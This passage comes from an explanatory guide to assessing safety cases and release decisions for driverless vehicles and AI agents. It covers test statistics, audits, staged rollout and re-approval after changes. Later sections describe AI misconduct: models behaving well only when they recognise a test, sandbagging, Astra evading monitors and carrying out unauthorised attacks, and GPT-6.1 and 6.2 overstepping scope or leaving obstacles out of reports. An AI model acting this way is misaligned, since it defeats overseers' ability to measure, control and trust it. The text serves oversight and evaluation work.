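| The vehicle stops safely if a part fails | 200 tests with deliberate faults | In 14 tests it stopped in a cycle lane |
| The vehicle stays within its operating conditions | 50 attempts to send it outside the permitted streets | No test of whether it notices snow |
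| Injury collisions are rarer than one per million miles | 400,000 test miles without one | Too few miles |
| Later software will be as safe as the version tested | A written procedure for updates | Staff skipped it for two of the last nine updates |

For each row, she should ask whether she would expect the same evidence if the claim were false. A vehicle that cannot recognise snow would still pass all 50 tests that try to send it outside the permitted streets, so those tests are no evidence that it can recognise snow. Google DeepMind's reviewers tried a formal version of this question, based on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The two people who did it valued the exercise but did not find its outputs directly useful.

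A company can have a good procedure that people do not always follow. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025) give separate scores for procedural support, which means that the company has specified a process, and implementation support, which means that it can demonstrate using it. They also rate the status of each piece of evidence separately from the claim it supports, since a test report could fit a claim perfectly and still be an unsigned draft. Their method comes from Waymo, which uses such scores mainly for internal decisions, and they do not consider the scores conclusive on their own.

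Next, the assessor lists the assumptions. In Bloomfield and colleagues' notation, any claim asserted without justification is an assumption, even if it was never labelled as one. The delivery company assumes that its remote operators will have a working connection on every street, that its supplier will not change the camera without notice, and that customers will stand on the pavement while they collect their parcels. Each assumption needs an owner and a way to detect when it becomes false.

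When authors divide a claim into parts, they assume that the parts cover the whole. This assumption is easy to miss because it is in the structure of the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues call it a side claim and want authors to justify it. Here, the side claim is that the five subclaims cover every way a vehicle could injure somebody.

The assessor follows a single delivery from the depot to the doorstep and asks at each step who could be near the vehicle. The safety case doesn't consider that a customer might still have an arm in the parcel locker when the vehicle drives off. It also doesn't cover what the vehicle does after it has hit someone. In San Francisco, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian it had already hit.

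The equivalent for an AI agent is to map everything the agent works with. Google DeepMind's reviewers drew up their own map of an internal deployment, with eleven components, including the agent's memory and tools, the monitors, and the people who approve its work. The company's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model.

The assessor then writes the strongest counter-case she can, drawing on two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as the 14 stops in a cycle lane. An undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true but gives a reason to doubt the support for it. Her counter-case consists mostly of undercutting defeaters:

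- The test fleet drove its 400,000 miles in spring and summer, almost entirely in daylight. The service starts in autumn, when about two-fifths of its driving will be after dark.
- A safety operator was on board throughout and took over 31 times. If just one of those situations would otherwise have injured somebody, the best estimate of the collision rate would be 2.5 per million miles, well above the limit.
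- Engineers changed the software nine times during the trials, and version 4.2 has driven only 40,000 of the miles.

The company could have collected much the same evidence even if the vehicles were dangerous. The assessor therefore concludes that the evidence does not support the claim as written, though nothing she found shows that the vehicles are dangerous. She also records what would change her mind.

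| New information | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Reconstructions show that none of the 31 takeovers prevented an injury | Removes one objection to the mileage |
| Reconstructions show that several did | The verdict changes from "unsupported" to "probably false" |
| The vehicle stays still after touching a dummy in track trials | Resolves one of the missing hazards |
| Another 100,000 miles on dry summer days | Almost none |
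| A retrained detector, a new camera or a higher speed limit | The affected claims need a new assessment |

She should write this table before the new results arrive, for the same reason the safety plan set its acceptance criteria early. The conditions must also be measurable. Google DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors to the model within four months, but the reviewers objected that the company had not tied this limit to anything measurable.

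### How many clean miles are enough

The 400,000 miles sound impressive, so the assessor has to show why they are too few. If injury collisions happen at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e⁻ʳⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which such good luck would happen only 5% of the time:

e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. For the company's mileage, it gives an upper limit of:

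3 ÷ 400,000 = 7.5 injury collisions per million miles

The clean record is therefore compatible with a rate more than seven times the company's limit. To support a limit of one injury collision per million miles, the company needs about 3 million miles without one. If the test allows for one collision, the company needs 4.74 million miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving 80 miles a day would take over a year to cover even 3 million miles.

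The 95% in these calculations means that if the true rate were above the limit, the company would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this is not the same as a 95% chance that the vehicles are safe enough.

The test is also hard to pass. Even vehicles ten times safer than the limit requires would complete 3 million miles without an injury collision only about 74% of the time.

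Deaths are rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes much more driving. According to *Certified Control* (2021), driverless vehicles would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. At the time, Waymo had driven 20 million. Waymo's own analysis (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 and finds 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than among human drivers in the same areas. That is a lot of evidence about serious crashes, but still too few miles to support a claim about deaths alone.

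The same rule works for an AI agent if each run counts as one trial. About 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that repairs 500 faults a day could still fail every other day. That might be tolerable if a failure means a badly written log entry, but not if it means deleted customer data. Runs cost far less than miles, so the developer can afford more of them. But if the agent's mistakes depend mainly on the task, running 30 tasks 100 times each gives an effective sample size closer to 30 than to 3,000.

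### Giving credit for other evidence

The rule of three ignores everything the company learned before it drove on a street, including its track trials and the design of its emergency braking. Zhao and colleagues have a method that takes such knowledge into account without asking for more detail than anyone can justify. Suppose that, before the street trials, the engineers were 80% confident that the true rate was no more than a tenth of the limit, or 0.1 per million miles. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit this statement. If the engineers are right, the rate is exactly 0.1, and if they are wrong, it is just over 1. After n million clean miles, the probability that the vehicles meet the limit is at least:

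0.8e⁻⁰·¹ⁿ ÷ (0.8e⁻⁰·¹ⁿ + 0.2e⁻ⁿ)

The 400,000 clean miles raise this probability only from 80% to 85%. It reaches 95% after 1.73 million clean miles, well under 3 million. To reach 95%, engineers who started out 90% confident would need 0.83 million miles, while those who started out 50% confident would need 3.27 million.

The starting figure therefore matters as much as the driving, and the engineers who supply it want to launch. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults. A company with its first vehicle has no history of its own to use. The assessor should treat the 80% as a claim that needs evidence, and check how the result changes if the figure drops to 50%.

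### Why a clean record can mislead

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, and that the chance of a collision in one mile doesn't depend on what happened in earlier miles. Software updates break the first assumption. On the strict view in *Certified Control*, any change to the code invalidates the earlier statistics. If the assessor counts only the 40,000 miles that version 4.2 has driven, the upper limit rises to 75 injury collisions per million miles.

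That is probably too strict for a change to the delivery app, and Zhao and colleagues allow a middle course. If a simple safeguard such as emergency braking prevents most accidents, and nobody has altered it, the overall accident rate might stay roughly constant while the engineers retrain the rest of the system. But the company has to justify this assumption, because retraining changes which mistakes the safeguard must catch. Zhao and colleagues also reject the common shortcut of extrapolating a falling trend in human takeovers and treating it as a safety claim. Such a trend can help a company plan its testing, but it does not establish how safe the vehicles are.

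Unrepresentative tests can hide a problem completely. Suppose that the vehicles cause 0.5 injury collisions per million miles by day and 8 per million after dark. If 5% of the test miles are after dark, the average rate in testing is:

(0.95 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 8) ≈ 0.9 per million

That is just inside the limit. Once two-fifths of the driving takes place after dark, the average becomes:

(0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 8) = 3.5 per million

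The vehicles and software were the same in both calculations. More testing with the same mix of day and night would have made the company more confident in the wrong figure.

A company can also mislead itself by deciding when to stop a test after seeing its results. Suppose it plans to drive 3 million miles, has a collision, and extends the test to 4.74 million, the distance required with one collision. After a second collision, it extends the test to 6.3 million, the distance required with two. Each distance would be correct if the company had chosen it in advance. But the extensions give vehicles that are exactly at the limit three opportunities to pass, which raises their chance of passing from 5% to about 9%. Further extensions would raise it more. The safety plan should therefore fix the length of the test before testing starts, and the assessor should ask for the records of every test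 the company began, including those it abandoned.

An AI model might also recognise that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent recognises nine out of ten evaluations and behaves well whenever it does. Only about 300 of 3,000 clean runs would then be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognised every evaluation, no number of clean runs would be evidence of how it behaves in real use.

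A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind's safety case relied on its model failing certain tests. The reviewers pointed out that if the model could sandbag, those failures showed only the minimum it could do. Google DeepMind had acknowledged this weakness but gave no argument for ruling sandbagging out. A developer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, and can measure how often the model writes that it suspects it is being tested. Neither step catches a model that recognises a test without revealing it.

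### Edge Case's audit of Aurora

In June 2026 the engineering firm Edge Case announced the result of a three-month audit of the safety case for Aurora's driverless trucks. Aurora, which was expanding its network, had hired the firm in the first quarter of the year. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of its claims, and compared them with guidance from NHTSA and with standards including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. It found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

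This verdict is mostly about the document and how Aurora maintains it. A safety case could have all three qualities and still rely on 400,000 miles driven only in summer. Edge Case also said it had confirmed Aurora's claims with hard facts. That finding is more important, but outsiders cannot judge it without knowing which claims Edge Case checked.

Edge Case chose the sample itself and had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff. That is a strength, because a company that picks the claims for its auditor can avoid the weak ones. However, the announcement does not give the sample size or list any defects. Suppose a safety case contains 600 claims, 28 of them unsupported, and an auditor checks 60 at random. The auditor would miss all 28 about 5% of the time, so finding no unsupported claims in the sample would not rule out a couple of dozen in the full safety case. An auditor can do better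 by checking every claim that could lead to a death if it were false and sampling the rest.

Edge Case also disclosed that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on its board. According to the firm, he takes no part in selecting projects and does not review or influence its reports. That may well be true, but under Koopman's definition, independence depends on whether reviewers have an incentive to reach a particular verdict. Edge Case's managers answer to a board that includes the client's chief executive, and its auditors presumably know this. The disclosure lets readers take the connection into account but does not remove it. An auditor with no such connection could have checked the same sample.

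Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports the companies' claim that the audit was one of the first comprehensive reviews of an entire safety case, rather than of individual technologies or test results. Earlier audits covered less. For example, Waymo (2025) had the German testing company TÜV SÜD audit its methods, including how it demonstrates safety and manages remote assistance, after an earlier evaluation of its programme for emergency services. Aurora's audit was not an approval before release, because the company had already been running trucks with nobody at the wheel since the spring of 2025.

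Outsiders would probably learn more from Aurora's internal procedure than from the announcement. Aurora says that its staff assess the evidence for every claim and that a Safety Review Board hears about assumptions, limitations and open findings each quarter. Publishing a list of those open findings, with the auditor's comments, would let outsiders see what the audit had changed.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

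The outside review of Google DeepMind's case was published in April 2026 with its criticisms in full. Six people worked on it about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months. They had little contact with the company, which clarified the top claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft.

Google DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. The reviewers disputed the first claim with historical examples that involved no stealth, in which somebody had access to a powerful system and the ordinary checks failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight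 Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

These two examples suggest that ordinary oversight can fail even without a highly skilled saboteur. Both were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage by an AI model. But a company that wants to rule out severe harm has to account for accidents too, unless it narrows its claim to exclude them.

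The eleven tests of situational awareness also provided less evidence than eleven distinct tests would have, because nine were variations on one problem. In that problem, the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the behaviour under test, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the underlying ability in real use.

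Their most general argument is that no set of product tests can justify deploying an AI system that could cause severe harm. The company also needs evidence about its processes and its organisation, and the reviewers give four reasons:

- **Versions:** a test result applies to one version of the model, so the company must show that it controls changes and tests again after them.
- **Test equipment:** the software that runs the tests may contain errors. A model that helps to write that software could even tamper with it.
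- **Authority:** tests cannot show that anyone in the company has the power to resist commercial pressure when a result is bad.
- **Competence and culture:** a safety case is only as reliable as the people who produce and maintain it.

Driverless-vehicle companies already accept part of this argument. Aurora requires both product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence that its staff produced those results with enough rigour, review and independence.

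The reviewers support their argument mainly by citing established practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and medical devices. They do not measure how much process evidence improves a system's safety. Process evidence makes test results more trustworthy but cannot replace them, because a careful, well-run company can still build a dangerous model if nobody understands the danger.

Google DeepMind has a partial defence. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether the company had used it to make one or had published it as exploratory research. The company may also have change controls and lines of authority that it did not describe in the paper. The reviewers considered the case unusually explicit for the field and most of its gaps typical. If they are right, the gaps are a larger problem for other developers, whose arguments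 outsiders cannot examine in the same detail.

### The dispute over safety cases

Some critics doubt that AI companies should write safety cases at all. A team that has to argue for a conclusion will look for evidence that supports it, and a polished argument can make weak evidence look strong. Feakins and colleagues report Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They also cite Bowen and colleagues, who object that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling safety case.

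In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. The contractor had left over 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser had signed off the work without reading the contractor's reports.

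Feakins and colleagues call this kind of document "paper safety", an exercise in confirming what everyone already believes. They agree with the critics about the danger but blame the way AI researchers have adopted safety cases. Researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, but that justification works only if they also adopt the methods those industries use.

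The most important difference is timing. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed the final tests. AI safety cases tend to begin with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start before training, keep a hazard log, derive safety requirements from the hazards, and maintain the argument until they retire the system. They also want an explicit argument connecting each claim to its evidence. One published sketch of a safety case claimed that a model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and attached the evidence directly, without explaining why it was enough.

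These proposals answer the objection that testing stops once the document is finished, but they are less convincing as a cure for confirmation bias, because the Nimrod's safety case came from an established industry that already had hazard logs and independent advisers. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on AI models, and they note that AI has no settled industry standards to derive requirements from. Their example covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and uses evidence from existing research. It shows how an argument could be organised, but they have not tried it on a real release.

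The two camps of assurance specialists also disagree, though less than they seem to, about whether reviewers should read an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object to an influential proposal to give reviewers such an argument, called a "risk case", alongside the safety case. They point out that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Google DeepMind's reviewers wrote three counter-cases and recommend the practice. The two practices have different purposes, since advocates originally designed risk cases to replace safety cases, whereas a counter-case tests one. A counter-case is also the most direct remedy for the bias that worries the critics, provided that somebody who did not write the safety case writes it.

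An assessor can check for paper safety by asking the engineers when the safety case last led them to change the design. At the delivery company, the engineers twice lowered the speed limit beside parked vehicles because trials had failed, and the hazard log contains the dates. If a team cannot name such a change, it probably wrote the safety case to describe a vehicle it had already decided to launch.

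## Deciding on release, staged expansion and re-approval after changes

The delivery company's assessor has concluded that the evidence does not support the claim about 100 vehicles, but the company still has to decide whether to launch. Her report could settle that decision or have no effect on it, depending on what the company agreed beforehand to do if her verdict was negative.

### Advice, compulsory fixes and vetoes

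A negative assessment could serve as advice, as a compulsory list of repairs or as a veto, the three possibilities that Koopman raises.

If the assessor's report is only advice, the chief executive weighs it against the next instalment of investors' funding and may launch anyway. Leaving the decision to the chief executive has some merit, because the assessor can be wrong and the chief executive can consider benefits that the assessor was never asked to examine. But the chief executive also loses the most from a delay. Koopman suggests that when a company cites its independent advisory board as proof of safety, journalists should ask whether the board has an absolute veto.

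A compulsory list works well for problems that engineers can fix, such as vehicles halting in cycle lanes or missing trials with wheelchairs and prams, which can be run in a fortnight. It works badly for a finding such as "too few miles", which nobody can fix before the launch date. Managers who have closed nine items out of ten will feel almost finished, even if the remaining item is the most important.

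If the assessor has a veto, the company can't launch until she agrees. She will be blamed for an accident but not for a delay, so she may keep asking for one more month of trials. The company can limit this by having her state in advance what evidence would change her mind, as the delivery company's assessor did.

The delivery company could combine these powers. Every finding about a potentially fatal hazard would go on the compulsory list, and only the assessor could close it. The launch already requires the technical authority's agreement, which would serve as the veto. The company's dissent procedure would cover any attempt to overrule that veto.

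Requiring a favourable assessment, as Koopman recommends, turns pressure to launch on time into pressure to pass. The cheapest way to pass, however, may be to find a more lenient assessor. Suppose that the vehicles are not safe enough and that any one firm has a 10% chance of approving them by mistake. A company that tries five firms in turn and keeps the first approval succeeds with a probability of:

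1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The real figure could be higher, because the company would look for lenient firms instead of choosing at random. The requirement therefore helps only if the company cannot easily change assessors. The board should appoint the assessor at the start of the project and record every firm the company approached. If the board replaces the assessor, the new one should receive all of the previous assessor's findings and answer each in writing. Managers would then have fewer ways to pass the assessment without improving the vehicles.

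### What the decision record must hold

After the negative verdict, the delivery company's engineers repair the faults they can and produce software version 4.3. The managers give up the idea of launching 100 vehicles at once and apply to start with five. The record of that decision might look like this:

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Software 4.3, with the detector, camera model and street map it was tested with |
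| Operating conditions | Approved streets and speeds, daylight only, no snow |
| Residual risks | A child who appears 3 metres ahead; an injury rate that the trials could not measure precisely |
| Who accepted them | The chief executive and the technical authority, by name |
| Unresolved objections | The assessor thinks the trials included too little rain; the reply is attached |
| Conditions | Five vehicles, 25,000 miles at most, one remote operator for each vehicle |
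| Expiry | Nine weeks after the first delivery |
| Rollback plan | Remote operators stop the vehicles, depot staff collect them within two hours, and vans take over |

The names on the approval record matter because the people exposed to the residual risk are not the ones who accept it. Someone with the power to refuse approval has to answer for that risk on their behalf.

If an approval has an expiry date, the vehicles stop on that date unless somebody decides to continue. Without one, an approval for five vehicles in daylight can last unreviewed for years while the streets and the software change.

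Rollback plans often rely on reinstalling the previous version, which is not always safe or possible. The delivery company's previous version stopped in cycle lanes, so reinstalling it would restore a known hazard. A first release has no previous version, so rollback has to mean withdrawing the vehicles. For the AI agent that repairs software, the plan must also cover what the agent has already done, which requires backups that the agent cannot alter. A laboratory that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot roll back the release, because it cannot recall the copies.

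### How Waymo approves a release

Favaro et al., who all work at Waymo, describe twelve criteria for judging a new version of its driving system.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
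| Collision avoidance | How it handles conflicts that other road users cause |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Traffic violations, compared with target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
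| High-severity situations | Coverage of situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Every risk still above "very low" after mitigation, and whether staff resolve it on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff watch road operations for new risks and can suspend the service |

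Some criteria measure how the vehicle drives, and others measure whether staff completed the safety work properly. Waymo tests collision avoidance by running the system through simulated conflicts and comparing it with a model of a sober, attentive driver. It predicts collision risk by combining real collisions with simulations of how near misses could have ended. The delivery company needs the same technique to find out what its safety operators prevented the 31 times they took over.

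Each criterion has an owner, who proposes a target, runs the tests and writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board then decides. The Board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, so nobody should be able to set a target to fit a result.

The board decides whether and how to release a version. It can leave out a new condition such as denser fog, introduce the version to the fleet gradually, cap the miles the fleet may drive, and divide those miles between cities. Favaro et al. count these choices themselves as safety measures, because total risk depends on how much the vehicles drive.

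The board relies heavily on judgement to form an overall view of twelve criteria, none of which outranks another. One failed target seldom leads to a refusal, although single events have blocked whole deployments in the past. Favaro et al. publish no numerical targets because they want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure.

A rule that blocks release whenever any criterion fails could block many sound versions. If each of twelve criteria wrongly failed a sound version 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, a sound version would pass all twelve only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). Executives would soon learn to explain failures away. But a board that is allowed to weigh one bad result against eleven good ones could excuse the bad one because the launch is late. The delivery company could let a few results block release on their own, such as an open hazard that could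 kill someone, and have the board weigh the rest.

Outsiders cannot tell how good Waymo's judgement is. When its vehicles illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, they broke a kind of rule that the seventh criterion covers. The vehicles may have missed the target, the target may have been too loose, or nobody may have tested for this situation. Waymo has staff who independently write and challenge its safety case, but Favaro et al. do not describe them having a vote on releases.

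### Five vehicles, then 25, then 100

The delivery company cannot drive enough injury-free miles before launch to prove its claim about the rate of injury collisions, but it can cap the vehicles' mileage while that rate is uncertain.

Suppose the true rate is 7.5 injury collisions per million miles, the highest rate still plausible after the 400,000 test miles, and each vehicle drives 80 miles a day. Five vehicles would cover about 25,000 miles in nine weeks, with 0.19 expected collisions. Another nine weeks with 25 vehicles would add 126,000 miles and 0.95 expected collisions, for a total of about 1.1. A fleet of 100 would cover about a million miles in the same 18 weeks, with 7.6 expected collisions.

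The true rate could be even worse, because the test miles came from spring and summer with an operator on board. The early steps should therefore stay close to the conditions the company has tested.

| Step | Conditions | Evidence needed before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 vehicles, nine weeks | Daylight, no snow | Every hazard that could kill is closed, the 31 takeovers have been reconstructed, and staff have rehearsed the rollback |
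| 25 vehicles, nine weeks | The same for four weeks, then five vehicles also work after dark | Results from the first step match the forecasts, and night trials on the track are complete |
| 100 vehicles | Day and night, no snow | Separate results for day and night match the forecasts, and remote operators have coped with a simulated citywide failure |

The company changes one thing at a time in the second step. If it added 20 vehicles and night driving in the same week, it could not easily tell which change had caused a bad result.

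Some hazards appear only in a large fleet. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo vehicles stopped in the streets as requests for remote help piled up. A fleet of five would hardly have strained the remote operators. The delivery company has to simulate such a failure before the last step, because the fleets in the first two steps are too small to produce it.

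Nine weeks with five vehicles will reveal little about the injury rate, but they can show whether the engineers forecast more common events accurately. Suppose the engineers predict two stranded vehicles per 10,000 miles, or five during the first step. If that forecast is right, the chance of ten or more strandings is only about 3%, so ten would be a good reason to doubt it, and probably the forecasts of rarer events too.

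The company should write down before each step what will halt it:

- a collision that injures anyone, whoever caused it
- a vehicle that drives on after touching a person
- a vehicle that leaves its operating conditions without detecting it
- ten stranded vehicles in the first 25,000 miles
- a day's driving for which the recordings are missing

Any remote operator may stop the fleet, but the technical authority and the assessor must both agree before it restarts. Under a rule like this, Cruise's taxis would already have been parked when its executives met the day after the pedestrian accident, and the executives would have needed data to restart the fleet.

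The rule will sometimes halt a safe fleet, for instance when a drunk driver hits a delivery vehicle. A halt causes little disruption with five vehicles but much more with 100, when thousands of customers are waiting. Managers will then want to shorten the list, so only the board should be able to loosen it, and never during a halt.

### Changes that reopen the decision

An approval covers the system that reviewers examined, so later changes can call for a new review. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists three kinds of change that make the company repeat its readiness analysis: safety-relevant software updates, expansion into entirely new areas, and a new vehicle platform. A company may also have to seek outside approval again after a change. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Cover Sheet* (2025) records that in March 2025 the company asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve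 a revised passenger safety plan because it was adding parts of the San Francisco Peninsula. The company submitted another revision, dated January 2026, after the DMV expanded the conditions in which Waymo could operate.

Four kinds of change should reopen approval for either of the invented systems.

| Change | Delivery vehicle | AI agent that repairs software | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
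| New model | A retrained detector | A newer language model | Everything that relied on tests of the old model |
| New city or setting | Streets with trams | Another company's servers | Claims that relied on the old surroundings |
| New permissions | A higher speed limit | The power to send emails | Claims that the system could not cause certain harms |
| Less human supervision | One remote operator for 20 vehicles | Commands that run without an engineer's approval | Results that depended on people correcting mistakes |

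Companies that build an agent on a supplier's model can miss changes to that model. If the supplier updates the model under the same name, the agent changes even though nobody at the company touched it. The contract should therefore fix the model version and require the supplier to give notice before replacing it.

Supervision can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, once engineers approve almost everything the agent proposes. The company should review the agent's release approval when the rejection rate or the time engineers spend reading proposals falls below a set level, even if no manager has announced a change.

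Bloomfield and colleagues divide the argument for a change into three claims: that the agreed change is adequate, that engineers implement and deploy it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The delivery company would struggle to support the last claim, because its staff skipped the update procedure for two of nine updates.

Small changes can add up even if each is acceptable, as Boeing's changes to MCAS did. The delivery company expects 46 ordinary updates a year outside its critical functions. If each made an injury 1% more likely, an increase no test would detect, the risk after a year would be 58% higher (1.01⁴⁶ ≈ 1.58). The assessor should therefore compare each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, not just with the previous version.

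### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

AI laboratories made several unusually public release decisions in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

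OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model on 3 September after judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI conceded that this restriction would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

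This was a staged release with restricted permissions, but OpenAI expanded access from selected organisations to paying customers within days. In its two safety posts about the launch, OpenAI did not name any result that would have prevented that expansion. In a few days, it could find an obvious fault, but probably not a rare one or a patient attacker.

Much of OpenAI's case compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Despite this large improvement, an attacker who made ten independent attempts on Astra at the same odds would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore added other safeguards, including classifiers that block harmful requests and monitors that stop unauthorised actions.

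Monitoring, one of those layers, had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break restrictions.

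Tests of that last claim gave conflicting results. OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran different simulations with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software they rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra sometimes went ahead after reasoning that the action was out of scope. The institute cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected the results.

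A model can be safer than its predecessor in one test and more dangerous in another, and neither comparison shows that the predecessor was safe enough. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI disclosed more of its reasons than most companies do, including facts that weakened its case. Compared with the delivery company's decision record, OpenAI's safety posts cover the residual risks and access conditions well, but they don't name who accepted those risks, list staff objections, or give an expiry date for the approval.

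### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less likely to give up on hard tasks. Customers want this persistence, but it probably made the model more likely to exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI had seen the same trade-off at Hugging Face, where its agents rarely gave up.

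Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but does not identify them. The decision to hold it back became public the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. This is reasonable evidence that an internal gate can stop a release despite commercial pressure. Refusing was easier than in some cases, though, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

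The next version makes the decision harder to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) points out that this was days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. In a test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the model ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cyber assistance, which left the model less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

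Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) also reports two regressions described in OpenAI's safety documentation. In early tests, the new model resisted attempts to bypass its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted when it refuses. The new model's reports on its work also more often left out obstacles it had met, and OpenAI said it was still investigating why.

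Poor communication about completed work was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action, and GPT-6.2 may have met a standard that GPT-6.1 did not. But OpenAI has not published the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the standard changed. They could have told if OpenAI had published a limit, such as the share of reports that can omit a serious obstacle.

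### Anthropic's pause commitment

Companies can also rewrite their standards openly. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version without that promise. Anthropic now expects to delay a dangerous model only if the company has a significant lead over its competitors. In exchange, it committed to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

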